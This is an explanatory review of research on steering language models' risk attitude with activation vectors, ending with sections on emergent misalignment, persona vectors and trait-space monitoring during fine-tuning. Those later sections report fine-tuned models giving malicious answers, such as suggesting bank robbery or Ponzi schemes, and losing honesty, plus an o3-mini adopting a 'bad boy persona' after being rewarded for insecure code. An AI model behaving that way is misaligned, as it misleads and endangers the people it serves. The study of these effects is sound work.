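In the choice test, steering had no effect on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which took the risky option with 100% probability in all four cases. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. A ceiling explains why steering couldn't raise that probability, but not why negative steering failed to lower it, unless the model's preference for the risky option was too strong for the vectors to overcome.

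The ratings test is less like the lotteries, so it is a more direct test of whether the direction is general. The model rated the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own, from 1 (not risky at all) to 7 (extremely risky). The vector from sampled choices moved the ratings most in both directions, though with positive steering it only narrowly beat the one from certainty equivalents (t = 2.41 across the 150 activities, against 88.95 for its lead over the word vector). With negative steering, the word vector did better than the one from certainty equivalents. On the 2B model, where all the vectors did affect ratings, sampled choices again came first and certainty equivalents came last. The statistical tests treat the activities as the sample, so they don't show how the methods would rank on other models.

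For the free-text test, the researchers gave the model openings such as "I think riding a motorcycle" and steered its final layer as it continued the text. With positive steering along the sampled-choice vector, the model called riding a motorcycle "very exhilarating" and described stealing a cable TV connection as a more minor kind of theft. Negative steering produced more disapproval and more warnings overall. The certainty-equivalent vector had less consistent effects. Negative steering along it should have made the model cautious, but the model called motorcycling "absolutely amazing", and with positive steering it mentioned the dangers.

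The text remained fluent at full strength, at least in the published examples, which partly answers the worry about broken output. But the changes go beyond risk. The cable theft sounds less wrong as well as less dangerous, and the motorcycle ride sounds more fun. A direction for how appealing something is might produce the same changes, and appeal is close to what the regression had to predict.

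### One recipe, but perhaps not one direction

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the changed preferences carry over to tasks far from the original lotteries. However, they fitted a separate vector at each layer, and the sampled-choice vector that worked best on choices comes from layer 39, while the one that worked best on ratings comes from layer 8. Their results therefore show that the same method works for both tasks, but don't establish that a single direction does.

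They note that ratings respond at earlier layers than choices, and compare this with people, who perceive before they decide. But the pattern is uneven, since the best layer for ratings was 8 for one preference-based vector and 28 for the other. They also say the best layer was at a similar relative depth in the 2B model, but for the sampled-choice vector it was about a fifth of the way up the original model (layer 8 of 42) and more than halfway up the 2B model (layer 15 of 26).

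The two preference-based vectors come from the same gambles and the same activations, and differ only in how the researchers measured the model's preferences. They should therefore agree if both measurements picked up one general risk direction. Their correlation (the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's average entry) was −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. The agreement at layer 41, near the top of the model, is far beyond chance, but the vectors share only about 41% of their variance there.

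Two vectors can have low agreement even when they carry the same information. When several entries of the activations rise and fall together, Lasso may keep one and drop the others more or less arbitrarily, which could explain the result at layer 10. The opposite signs at layer 1 are harder to explain this way. The agreement appears only in the upper half of the model, whereas the sampled-choice vector had its largest effect on ratings at layer 8.

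Other studies disagree about how broadly such vectors affect behavior. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, report that several models have a "risk axis" that steers lottery choices and affects impatience, but only weakly affects how selfishly the models divide money. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* finds that vectors built from a model's own choices in either a card task or a balloon task keep only about 7% of their effect when applied to the other.

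### A taste for risk or a lower estimate of the danger

A steered model might gamble more because its tolerance for risk has increased, which economists would call a change in preferences, or because it treats the bad outcome as less likely, which they would call a change in beliefs. The ratings make it hard to rule out a change in beliefs. Two people can agree on how dangerous a bungee jump is even if one is keen to jump and the other is terrified, so a vector that changes the rating may have changed the model's estimate of the danger without changing its risk preferences.

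Choices can't settle the matter by themselves. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, explain the problem using medical diagnosis. Suppose a model puts the probability that a patient is ill at p, and missing an illness costs c times as much as a false alarm. A model that minimises its expected cost diagnoses illness when

p·c > 1 − p

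With p = 0.2 and c = 5, calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of 1.0 and calling the patient ill has an expected loss of 0.8, so the model says "ill". If it says "healthy" after steering, its estimate of the probability may have fallen to 0.1, which makes the losses 0.5 and 0.9. Or the estimate may still be 0.2 while c has fallen to 3, which makes them 0.6 and 0.8.

The problem is an old one in economics, and observing more choices doesn't solve it. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes it in general terms for an agent who values a bet at (1 − μ)u₀ + μu₁, where μ is the probability of some event and u₀ and u₁ are the utilities of the payoffs without and with it. Replacing μ with another probability ν, while multiplying u₁ by μ/ν and u₀ by (1 − μ)/(1 − ν), predicts exactly the same choices. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the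 same whether or not the event happens. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a case where this assumption fails, in which a woman privately gives her sick husband a 10% chance of recovery. Her bets on his recovery reveal that figure only if money would be worth as much to her if he didn't recover as if he did.

Lotteries seem to avoid the problem because the prompt states the odds. But a steered model could act as though a stated 80% were higher or lower. Let w be the weight it effectively gives to the stated probability, and let its utility be u(x) = x^ρ, so that ρ = 1 means risk neutrality and ρ = ½ is the square root. For a gamble with a single prize x, the certainty equivalent is

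CE = x · w^(1/ρ)

One choice in the test by Zhu and colleagues is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. If the model uses the stated odds and has a square-root utility (ρ = 0.5), the gamble's certainty equivalent is 4,000 × 0.8² = $2,560, so the model prefers the sure $3,000. Steering could make it gamble by increasing ρ to 1, which raises the certainty equivalent to $3,200. Steering could also leave ρ unchanged and make the model treat 80% as 90%, which raises the certainty equivalent to $3,240. The test can't distinguish these explanations because all four of its gambles have only one nonzero payoff. For such gambles, whatever the prize or stated odds, every ρ has some set of probability weights that gives the same certainty equivalents.

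Gambles with more than one prize can help separate w from u if we assume a formula for each. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fits both formulas to the choices of models steered towards fear. Both of its steering methods lowered ρ below 1, which makes a model more risk-averse. With one method, the models also gave little weight even to high stated probabilities. Steering a model towards an emotion can evidently change both w and u at once, and a risk vector might too.

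### Measuring beliefs and choices separately

The obvious remedy is to ask the model for its estimate as well as its decision. Yamin and colleagues did this with four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, on four diagnostic problems. In one prompt they asked how likely the patient was to have the condition, and in another they asked for a diagnosis and allowed the model to defer. They then inferred the relative penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the decisions, given the stated probabilities.

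They also tried to change only the models' beliefs by putting the correct probability into the prompt. If the models' preferences had stayed the same, the new probabilities and old costs together should have predicted how much their decisions improved. Those predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When the researchers also let the costs change, the correlation rose to 0.75. Some of that increase is expected because they estimated the new costs from the same decisions they were predicting. Still, when given the probability, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. The researchers steered with prompts, but a vector aimed at risk attitude could easily have the opposite side effect and change beliefs.

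Some evidence suggests that steering with a vector closer to belief than to risk attitude can change how cautiously a model behaves. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a confidence vector to steer whether Gemma 3 27B answered a question or abstained. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the low-confidence end and 7.0% at the high-confidence end. This drop could look like much greater boldness even if only the model's confidence changed. However, the paper defines confidence as the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the vector may also contain some of the willingness to answer that it is supposed to explain.

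*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates risk attitude from perception of danger more directly. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 100 people on flying a drone through wind, deciding how urgently to treat patients and investing money. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the decisions into five levels from most cautious to most aggressive. They then fitted a curve for the expected decision at each level of perceived danger. The curve's average height measures risk attitude, and its slope measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. A model that misjudges the danger moves along its curve, while a model more willing to take risks has a higher curve.

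Five of the six models kept the same order from cautious to aggressive in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The slopes were much less stable. The consistent order fits the idea that models have a general attitude to risk before anyone fine-tunes them on gambles, but six models is a small sample, and the agreement is perfect only without Grok 4. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after the flight, so their ratings may partly reflect how it went. The evidence is also purely behavioural, so it can't show whether the stable attitude corresponds to an activation direction.

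The same method could test a steering vector. Suppose a model normally rates the danger of a situation at 60 and makes a level 2 decision, but after steering it rates the danger at 40 and makes a level 3 decision. If the unsteered model also makes level 3 decisions whenever it rates the danger at 40, the vector has changed only its estimate of the danger. If the steered model had instead made a level 4 decision at that rating, its attitude would have changed as well. This test needs ratings and choices for the same question, but Zhu and colleagues collected ratings for the 150 activities and choices for the four lotteries.

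The models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on choices called themselves risk-takers, which suggests that the training changed more than their estimates of the odds. A model that only underestimated danger would probably not call itself a risk-taker, because its gambles would be sensible by its own estimates.

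## The case for separate directions for choices and self-descriptions

If a single direction controlled both how a model gambles and how it describes itself, a vector that changed one should also change the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026) and found that most of their vectors changed only one of the two. This is the strongest evidence for separate directions.

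Researchers already knew that language models' self-descriptions are a poor guide to their behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, prompted models to adopt a persona with a particular level of self-control. This changed the models' self-descriptions but not how they played a risky card game. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, then examined whether the questions had been too general. They gave eleven models a standard personality questionnaire and specific questions about how they intended to play the card game. The personality scores didn't predict play. The stated intentions predicted it weakly, with a correlation of 0.22, but not when the model played in a separate conversation. In people, intentions and behaviour typically correlate at about 0.47.

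The questionnaires might also have missed how language models differ from each other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) addresses this with 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing harmless requests. The models' self-descriptions still did not match their behaviour, except on wordiness.

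All of these studies compared answers to prompts that put the model in very different contexts, such as a questionnaire and a card game, so the mismatch could come from the prompts. Steering reduces this problem because researchers can add the same vector to the same layers, at a matched strength, in both tasks. The lottery experiments in the previous section used different layers for choices and ratings and had no random vectors for comparison. The October study improved on both points.

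### Nine ways to build a risk vector

The researchers used four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They built risk vectors for each model in nine ways, mostly by taking the difference between average activations in a risky and a cautious condition. The nine methods fall into four families:

- Task instructions (two methods). One compares orders to "take maximum risks" and flip as many cards as possible with orders to be extremely cautious. The other compares statements of intent, such as a plan to follow a "gain-seeking" or a "loss-averse" strategy.
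- The model's own choices (two methods). The researchers showed the model many versions of a game and ranked them by how far it tended to go in each. They then compared its activations on the versions where it went furthest with those where it held back. One method uses the difference of averages and the other a probe.
- Risk dispositions (three methods). These use descriptions of bold and cautious people, such as someone who goes skydiving without hesitation and someone who avoids dangerous sports. They don't mention the games.
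- Big Five profiles (two methods). The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People who take more risks tend to score high on openness and extraversion and low on the other three, so the vectors combine the traits in that pattern without mentioning risk.

Two games measured the models' choices. In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards. Most earn points, but a few loss cards carry a large penalty and end the round. The model receives the number of loss cards and the stakes, and chooses in advance how many cards to turn over.

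In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns a little money, but the balloon bursts after an unknown number of pumps, and the player then loses everything earned on it. Here too, the model chooses the number of pumps in advance.

The researchers measured self-descriptions with two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "is talkative" and "tends to be disorganized", none of which mentions risk. The researchers combined the answers into one score using the risk-taker's pattern of traits. On the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race. These ratings measure willingness, which is closer to risk attitude than the ratings of danger in the lottery experiments.

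For every question, the researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. In the card game, for example, they computed

log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

They did this once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and called the difference between the two results the swing.

A swing is hard to interpret by itself because almost any vector disturbs a model a little, and some models are easier to disturb than others. In the card game, the steering vectors' effects varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral. The researchers therefore added eight random vectors to each model at the same strength. The standard deviation of the random vectors' swings is one "control SD". If one control SD is 0.05, a risk vector with a swing of 0.4 has an effect of 8 control SDs.

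They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the random vectors' average. They chose this strict threshold because eight random vectors give only a rough estimate of the spread. They also repeated the measurements in 20 conditions that varied the wording of the method, the layers they steered and an unrelated role for the model, such as makeup artist or software developer.

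### Which vectors changed which answers

The vectors built from descriptions of people changed the models' self-descriptions but not their choices. The risk dispositions and Big Five profiles together gave 40 combinations of method, model and game, and none passed the threshold for choices. On the questionnaires, 31 of 40 passed.

By contrast, the vectors built from the models' own choices passed the threshold for choices in all 16 combinations, but their typical effect on self-descriptions was no larger than a random vector's. The table gives the median effects in control SDs.

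| Source of the vector | Choices | Self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk dispositions | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The control SD is a small unit, so an effect of 42 control SDs is less large than it sounds. One own-choice vector built from the card game moved card choices by 0.85 in log-odds, enough to raise the probability of turning over more than half the cards from 30% to 50%.

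The own-choice vectors also had little effect outside the game they came from. The same card-game vector moved balloon choices by 0.12, while the balloon-game vector moved balloon choices by 1.63 but card choices by 0.03. Across both methods, both games and all four models, the own-choice vectors had 7% as much effect on the other game as on their own (95% interval 3% to 13%). This result is also relevant to whether a learned risk attitude can transfer between domains.

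The description-based vectors did not work better at higher strengths. The researchers raised the strength from half to eight times its usual value, and the average effect on choices stayed between 0.0 and 1.3 control SDs. A few combinations passed the threshold at higher strengths, but not always in the right direction. For example, three of these vectors made Qwen more cautious in the card game, while some made other models pump the balloon more.

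The effects on self-descriptions are less uniform than the medians suggest. The Big Five vectors' effect on the Big Five questionnaire is close to circular, because a vector for open, outgoing and careless people will almost inevitably raise a score that counts open, outgoing and careless answers. The effect on DOSPERT is more informative, but it varied between models. In Qwen and OLMo, neither the thrill-seeking vector nor one of the Big Five vectors clearly pushed DOSPERT answers towards risk, and some of the effects went the other way. Control SDs are also a poor unit for this questionnaire, because converting to them makes the models look less alike. The researchers therefore call the pooled DOSPERT results the weakest in the set.

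They also gave the model the text behind each vector as a prompt. The methods ranked in a similar order, with descriptions of people affecting mainly self-descriptions and task instructions affecting both kinds of answer. But this time the descriptions of people also had some effect on choices, always in the intended direction and typically about a sixth as large, in log-odds, as their effect on self-descriptions. The model seems to act a little on a description of a bold person when it reads one in the prompt, which the steering results alone would not suggest.

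### Risk or just large numbers

The task instructions look like the best candidate for a shared direction because they passed the threshold in 11 of 16 combinations for choices and 24 of 32 for self-descriptions. However, an instruction to take risks by flipping many cards is also an instruction to give a large number.

To separate the two, the researchers built twelve vectors from surface features. One came from the difference between "Always turn over many cards" and the same sentence with "few". Others captured numbers in general, the games' vocabulary, the rating-scale format, or agreement with questionnaire statements. The "many cards" vector moved choices in the card game about one and a half times as far as the "take maximum risks" vector, even though its source sentences didn't mention risk or reward.

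The researchers then removed from each steering vector whatever it shared with these twelve. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices (95% interval 18% to 47%), and the remaining effect did not pass the threshold at any strength. They kept about two thirds of their effect on self-descriptions. Most of the loss in the effect on choices came from the two quantity vectors, for turning many cards and making many pumps. Removing only the overlap with these two cut the effect to 43% of its original size, whereas removing the overlap with the rating-format vector did not reduce it.

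The figure is 14% instead of 32% if the average gives more weight to vectors with large effects. Neither remainder can be distinguished from the effect of a random vector, so the conclusion is the same.

But choosing a larger number in these games means turning over more cards, which is taking more risk. The researchers acknowledge that the cues "may express part of the intended task policy", so removing them could also remove some of the risk attitude. Still, the own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, so a model can be made to turn over more cards without relying on those cues. A game in which the bold answer is a small number would help, such as one that asks how many cards the model would leave face down.

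### A bold player or a good set of cards

The way the researchers built the own-choice vectors creates a different problem. The versions of the card game differ in their stakes and number of loss cards, so a player with a fixed attitude to risk should go further in some versions than in others.

Suppose that each gain card pays 20 points, a loss card costs 250, and the player keeps the points from earlier cards. With n cards left, L of them loss cards, a risk-neutral player turns another card as long as

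20 × (n − L) > 250 × L

The player keeps turning over cards as long as 20 times the number of gain cards left is more than 250 times the number of loss cards left. If there is one loss card among the 32, the player stops when 13 cards are left, having turned over 19. (With 14 cards left, 260 is more than 250, but with 13 left, 240 is less.) If there are three loss cards, the player turns over none, because 20 × 29 = 580 is already less than 250 × 3 = 750. The player is equally willing to take risks in both games, but the second game is much worse.

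The own-choice method compares activations from games where the model turns many cards with activations from games where it turns few. The difference may therefore be a direction for how favourable the game looks. If so, adding it would make the model treat an ordinary game as a good one, changing its estimate of the odds or stakes rather than its attitude to risk.

This would explain why the own-choice vectors strongly affect choices but hardly affect self-descriptions or carry over to the other game. A person who learns that a deck contains fewer loss cards will turn over more cards, but has no reason to describe themselves as bolder or to pump a balloon further. If this is right, the own-choice results are weak evidence of where the model represents risk attitude. The researchers could test this by keeping the game fixed and comparing activations when an unrelated change in the prompt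 makes the model choose differently.

The results for description-based vectors don't have this problem. These vectors changed how willing the models said they were to take risks, but didn't change the models' choices. This is probably the most important finding for the separate-directions view.

### Perpendicular vectors and shared later steps

The vectors that moved choices were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-descriptions. The researchers compared vectors layer by layer and averaged the absolute cosine similarities, leaving out the task instructions because they moved both. Two vectors that moved the same kind of answer had an average similarity 0.41 higher than two that moved different kinds. The pattern held in all four models, and each reached the lowest possible p-value. The significance test can't add much, though, because there are only 21 ways to assign the labels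 to two choice vectors and five self-description vectors, so the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

Some of this separation could come from how the researchers recorded the activations. They took the own-choice vectors from the point just before the model named a number, but took most of the description-based vectors from neutral text. Activations at those two points may differ in many ways unrelated to risk. The researchers argue that this doesn't explain which answers a vector moves, since prompts gave a similar ordering and have no such recording point. That is a good argument about the vectors' effects, but it doesn't show how much of the angle between the vectors comes from the recording method.

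Perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect. If the gap between two answers rises at the same rate along (1, 0) and (0, 1), either vector will change the answer, although their cosine similarity is 0. The researchers cite an earlier search that found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that could each make a model write code. So the angles alone don't show that choices and self-descriptions depend on different things.

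The researchers also removed from each vector every component it shared with the families that moved the other kind of answer, then added the remainder to the model. The task-instruction vectors kept 97% of their effect on choices and 102% of their effect on self-descriptions. The own-choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on choices. The small overlap between the vectors therefore contributed almost nothing to these effects. By combining vectors, the researchers could also move choices and self-descriptions together or in opposite directions.

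Removing a direction from the added vector changes only what goes into the model. Later layers can transform that vector, so its effect might still depend on the removed direction. To test this, the researchers removed the direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. Both procedures remove several perpendicular directions by repeating the ablation step described earlier for each one.

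For example, suppose the researchers add the vector (1, 0), and a later layer copies the first number into the second, giving (1, 1). The answer depends only on the second number. Removing the direction (0, 1) from the steering vector changes nothing, because (1, 0) has no component along it. Removing it from the activations after the copying sets the second number to 0, so the steering vector no longer affects the answer.

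The results fit this picture. For each family, the researchers removed the directions of other families that moved the same kind of answer, and measured how much of the effect was left:

| Vectors and what they changed | Removed from the vector | Removed from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions, choices | 92% | 61% |
| Own choices, choices | 92% | 40% |
| Risk dispositions, self-descriptions | 72% | 38% |
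| Big Five profiles, self-descriptions | 76% | 32% |

Vectors that start out largely separate therefore seem to rely on some of the same directions later in the model. A supporter of the shared-direction view could say that the common representation of risk attitude lies in these later steps, and that the researchers looked for it too early in the model.

The researchers think a more mundane explanation is more likely for self-descriptions. Every questionnaire answer is a number on a scale, so every vector has to act through whatever mechanism turns a change in the activations into a higher or lower number. Steering had essentially no effect on self-descriptions when they removed the twelve surface features from the activations, but it kept almost all of its effect when they removed twelve random directions instead. However, removing the surface features also changed the answers of unsteered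 models, so it may simply have damaged the models' ability to give ratings.

However, when the researchers removed the own-choice directions from the activations, the task-instruction vectors kept only 29% of their effect on self-descriptions. This suggests that something in the activations that varies with the model's choices also affects how it describes itself. The researchers don't interpret this result. It is the best evidence in their study for a connection between choices and self-descriptions, although the own-choice directions might also be involved in producing numbers.

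### A similar gap in people

Psychologists have found that measures of risk attitude are also inconsistent in people. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from about 579,000 respondents. People's answers about whether they like taking risks correlated with their behaviour in gambles and similar tasks at about 0.1 or less. Different behavioural tasks correlated with each other at an average of 0.20.

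Studies disagree on whether behavior in the balloon game correlates with answers to questionnaires about risk. According to *CogBench* (2024), the researchers who introduced the game in 2002 reported a significant correlation. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* reports a correlation with DOSPERT of only 0.084, which was not significant. A language model whose balloon choices and DOSPERT answers don't move together is therefore not behaving very differently from people.

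Measurement noise explains part of the gap in people. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.61 for questions about liking risk and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Even if both measured the same trait, they would correlate at only √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. An observed correlation of 0.1 would therefore correspond to a true one of roughly 0.26, which is still weak. Noise doesn't seem to be the main cause, though, since reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures. In the steering experiments, repeating a question gives exactly the same probabilities, so this kind of noise can't explain the results.

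However, low correlations don't rule out a general trait. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave people 39 measures of risk-taking. Correlations between different kinds of measure averaged only 0.03 to 0.13, according to a summary in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*. But they still found a general factor, alongside seven specific ones for areas such as health, money and traffic. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that the general factor accounted for 61% of the variance their model explained. Language models could similarly have a weak general risk direction and stronger ones for particular tasks.

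The comparison with humans is limited because the human studies measure whether people who call themselves risk-takers also gamble more than others, while the steering experiments test whether changing something inside one model changes both its choices and its self-descriptions. For example, two measures could be almost uncorrelated across people and still both respond to the same drug.

### Why fine-tuned models might behave differently

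Kocielnik, Song and colleagues did not fine-tune any of their models on choices. They suggest that such training "can strengthen a coupling that is weak in the base representation". That would mean choices and self-descriptions depend on largely separate directions in an ordinary model, and that training it to gamble can connect them more closely.

Separate directions can't be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B, where a single trained vector changed both choices and self-descriptions while the model's weights stayed frozen. The two may be more strongly connected in Gemma than in the four models in the October study, or training may find a vector that the nine methods miss.

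A small example shows how, under the second explanation, adding the own-choice vector could change only a model's choices, while training the same model on choices also changes its self-descriptions. Suppose the gap between risky and safe choices rises fastest along (0.8, 0.6), while the gap between bold and cautious self-descriptions depends only on the second number, so it rises along (0, 1). If the own-choice method finds the vector (1, 0), adding it raises the first gap by 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged. Training on choices would instead move towards (0.8, 0.6), which raises the first gap by 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and the second by 0.6.

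In this case, choices and self-descriptions still depend on different directions, but the directions overlap. The nearly constant vector that training adds to Gemma would then be a mixture, not a pure direction for risk attitude. So the Gemma results and the October results may both be right, but the strict form of the shared-direction view would be wrong.

The way the researchers measured behaviour may also make the separation look larger than it is. They read each choice from the model's probabilities for a single answer, before it had written anything. A model that reasons in words first might write that it enjoys taking risks and then act accordingly, so a vector that changes only its self-description could also change its choice. Kocielnik and colleagues found a card-game correlation of 0.22 when a model's stated intentions were still in the prompt, which suggests that such an effect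 would be modest. The October study doesn't cover tasks with many steps, where a model sees the results of its choices and has more chances to refer back to what it has written.

The two sets of experiments also differ in model size, question format and layers, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. A direct test would be to fine-tune one of the four models on risky choices, extract the vector that training adds, and test it alongside the directions from the other nine methods. Suppose the vector changed the model's choices in the card and balloon games and its answers to both questionnaires, even after the researchers removed the description-based and own-choice directions from it. It would then contain a risk direction that the other nine methods had missed. If its effect on self-descriptions disappeared when they removed the description-based directions, the vector would be a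 mixture of separate directions for choices and self-descriptions.

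## The case that training shifts a broader character, not risk attitude alone

If the vector that training adds to Gemma is a mixture, it could contain more than an attitude to risk. On the broad-character view, training on gambles makes the model write more like a particular kind of person, who is bold but has other traits too. Most of the evidence comes from a different kind of fine-tuning, in which models trained on bad code or bad advice in one field then give malicious answers in others, an effect called emergent misalignment.

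### From bad advice to a bad character

Betley, Evans and others in the group behind the risky-choice experiment discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6% on a larger set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, concludes from this control that the model must be learning something other than the code. Writing flawed code for a class doesn't suggest malice the way slipping it to a customer does.

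Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* when they trained models on incorrect answers in eight fields, including personal finance and car maintenance. (This is not the Wang who led the Gemma experiments.) When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

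Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built two training sets that come closer to risk attitude, one of risky financial advice and one that encourages dangerous behaviour in extreme sports, alongside a third of bad medical advice. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives examples of risky financial answers, such as telling people to invest their emergency funds in volatile assets or to borrow in order to speculate. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The drop in honesty is easier to explain by a shift to a more reckless and unscrupulous character than by a narrow change in attitude to financial risk.

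The effect does not always occur. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained two smaller models on each of the three sets, but replaced half of the data with ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models, trained on risky financial advice, became clearly misaligned, at 18%.

### Measuring a shift towards a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a way of measuring such changes in July 2025. They first find a direction for a trait such as "evil", which they call a persona vector, and then measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model along it. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a similar procedure and set out the steps. They put 30 questions to the original model under five instructions that embody a trait and five that contradict it, which gives 150 activations of each kind. The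 direction d is again the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. They then run 115 neutral prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and compute

shift along the trait = (average after training − average before training) · d

For example, let the trait direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose training moves the average activation from (3, 1) to (5, 2). The fine-tuning shift is (2, 1), and its component along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The full shift has a length of about 2.24, so its cosine similarity with d is 2/2.24, or about 0.89. Most of the shift therefore lies along the trait direction.

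This only works if the direction still represents the same trait after training. *Intrinsic Guardrails* provides some support for this, since it found that the arrangement of personality directions stayed very similar in models that fine-tuning had corrupted.

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that a model's shift along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with how much it expressed the corresponding trait afterwards. They also found that training a model on maths problems with invalid solutions made it more evil, even though the solutions contained nothing evil.

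Nghiem and colleagues independently tested an "evil" vector of this type on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They saved 468 checkpoints during training on three datasets, one of them risky financial advice, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. For each model, they used four other datasets to learn how a shift along the vector translates into misalignment. The resulting test missed 8 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones. So models that become misaligned nearly always move along the evil direction, but many that stay safe do too. A test combining seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 safe ones.

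A control experiment with the extreme-sports data shows that a large shift in traits doesn't necessarily mean a model has become misaligned. For every dangerous answer, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to the same question, and they trained each model on one set or the other. Misalignment rates were 7.4% to 26.4% after training on the dangerous answers and less than 0.5% after training on the harmless ones. But the harmless answers still shifted the seven traits 72% as far as the dangerous ones did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. A LessWrong post on persona corruption and role miscasting similarly reports that fine-tuning moved all the personas a model can adopt in roughly the same direction, whether or not the model became misaligned.

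A large shift along a persona direction after training on gambles would not by itself show that the model's character had changed. The experiment would also need a comparison model trained on equally narrow choices that reflect no consistent attitude to risk.

### Different training sets, similar directions

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (June 2025) found that models trained on bad advice about different topics change in overlapping ways, which suggests that the training teaches more than something specific to each topic. They took one misaligned model and computed the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. According to the OpenAI researchers' summary, adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned.

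The OpenAI researchers found candidate directions without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few components from a set of 2.1 million directions. They trained it on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, before any chat training, and looked for the components that grew most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered the model with the top 1,000.

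The component with the strongest effect on misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The amount its activation increased after training distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activation also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, before tests of the model's answers detected any misalignment.

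One proposed explanation is that the base model learns many personas from its training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes a bad persona more active, because this raises the probability of that advice, and the persona's other habits come with it. Some reasoning models mentioned such a persona. For example, a version of o3-mini referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning after reinforcement learning had rewarded it for insecure code. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score, with no examples of how a bad character talks, so the details of that character probably came from the model itself.

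However, the evidence doesn't point to a single bad character. Another of the four strongest components responds to sarcastic advice that encourages unethical or reckless schemes, and several others also involve sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire component did increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any one component.

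*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, so the range of characters it can play becomes poorer and less distinct. Some of the model's odd answers would then come from confusion between characters.

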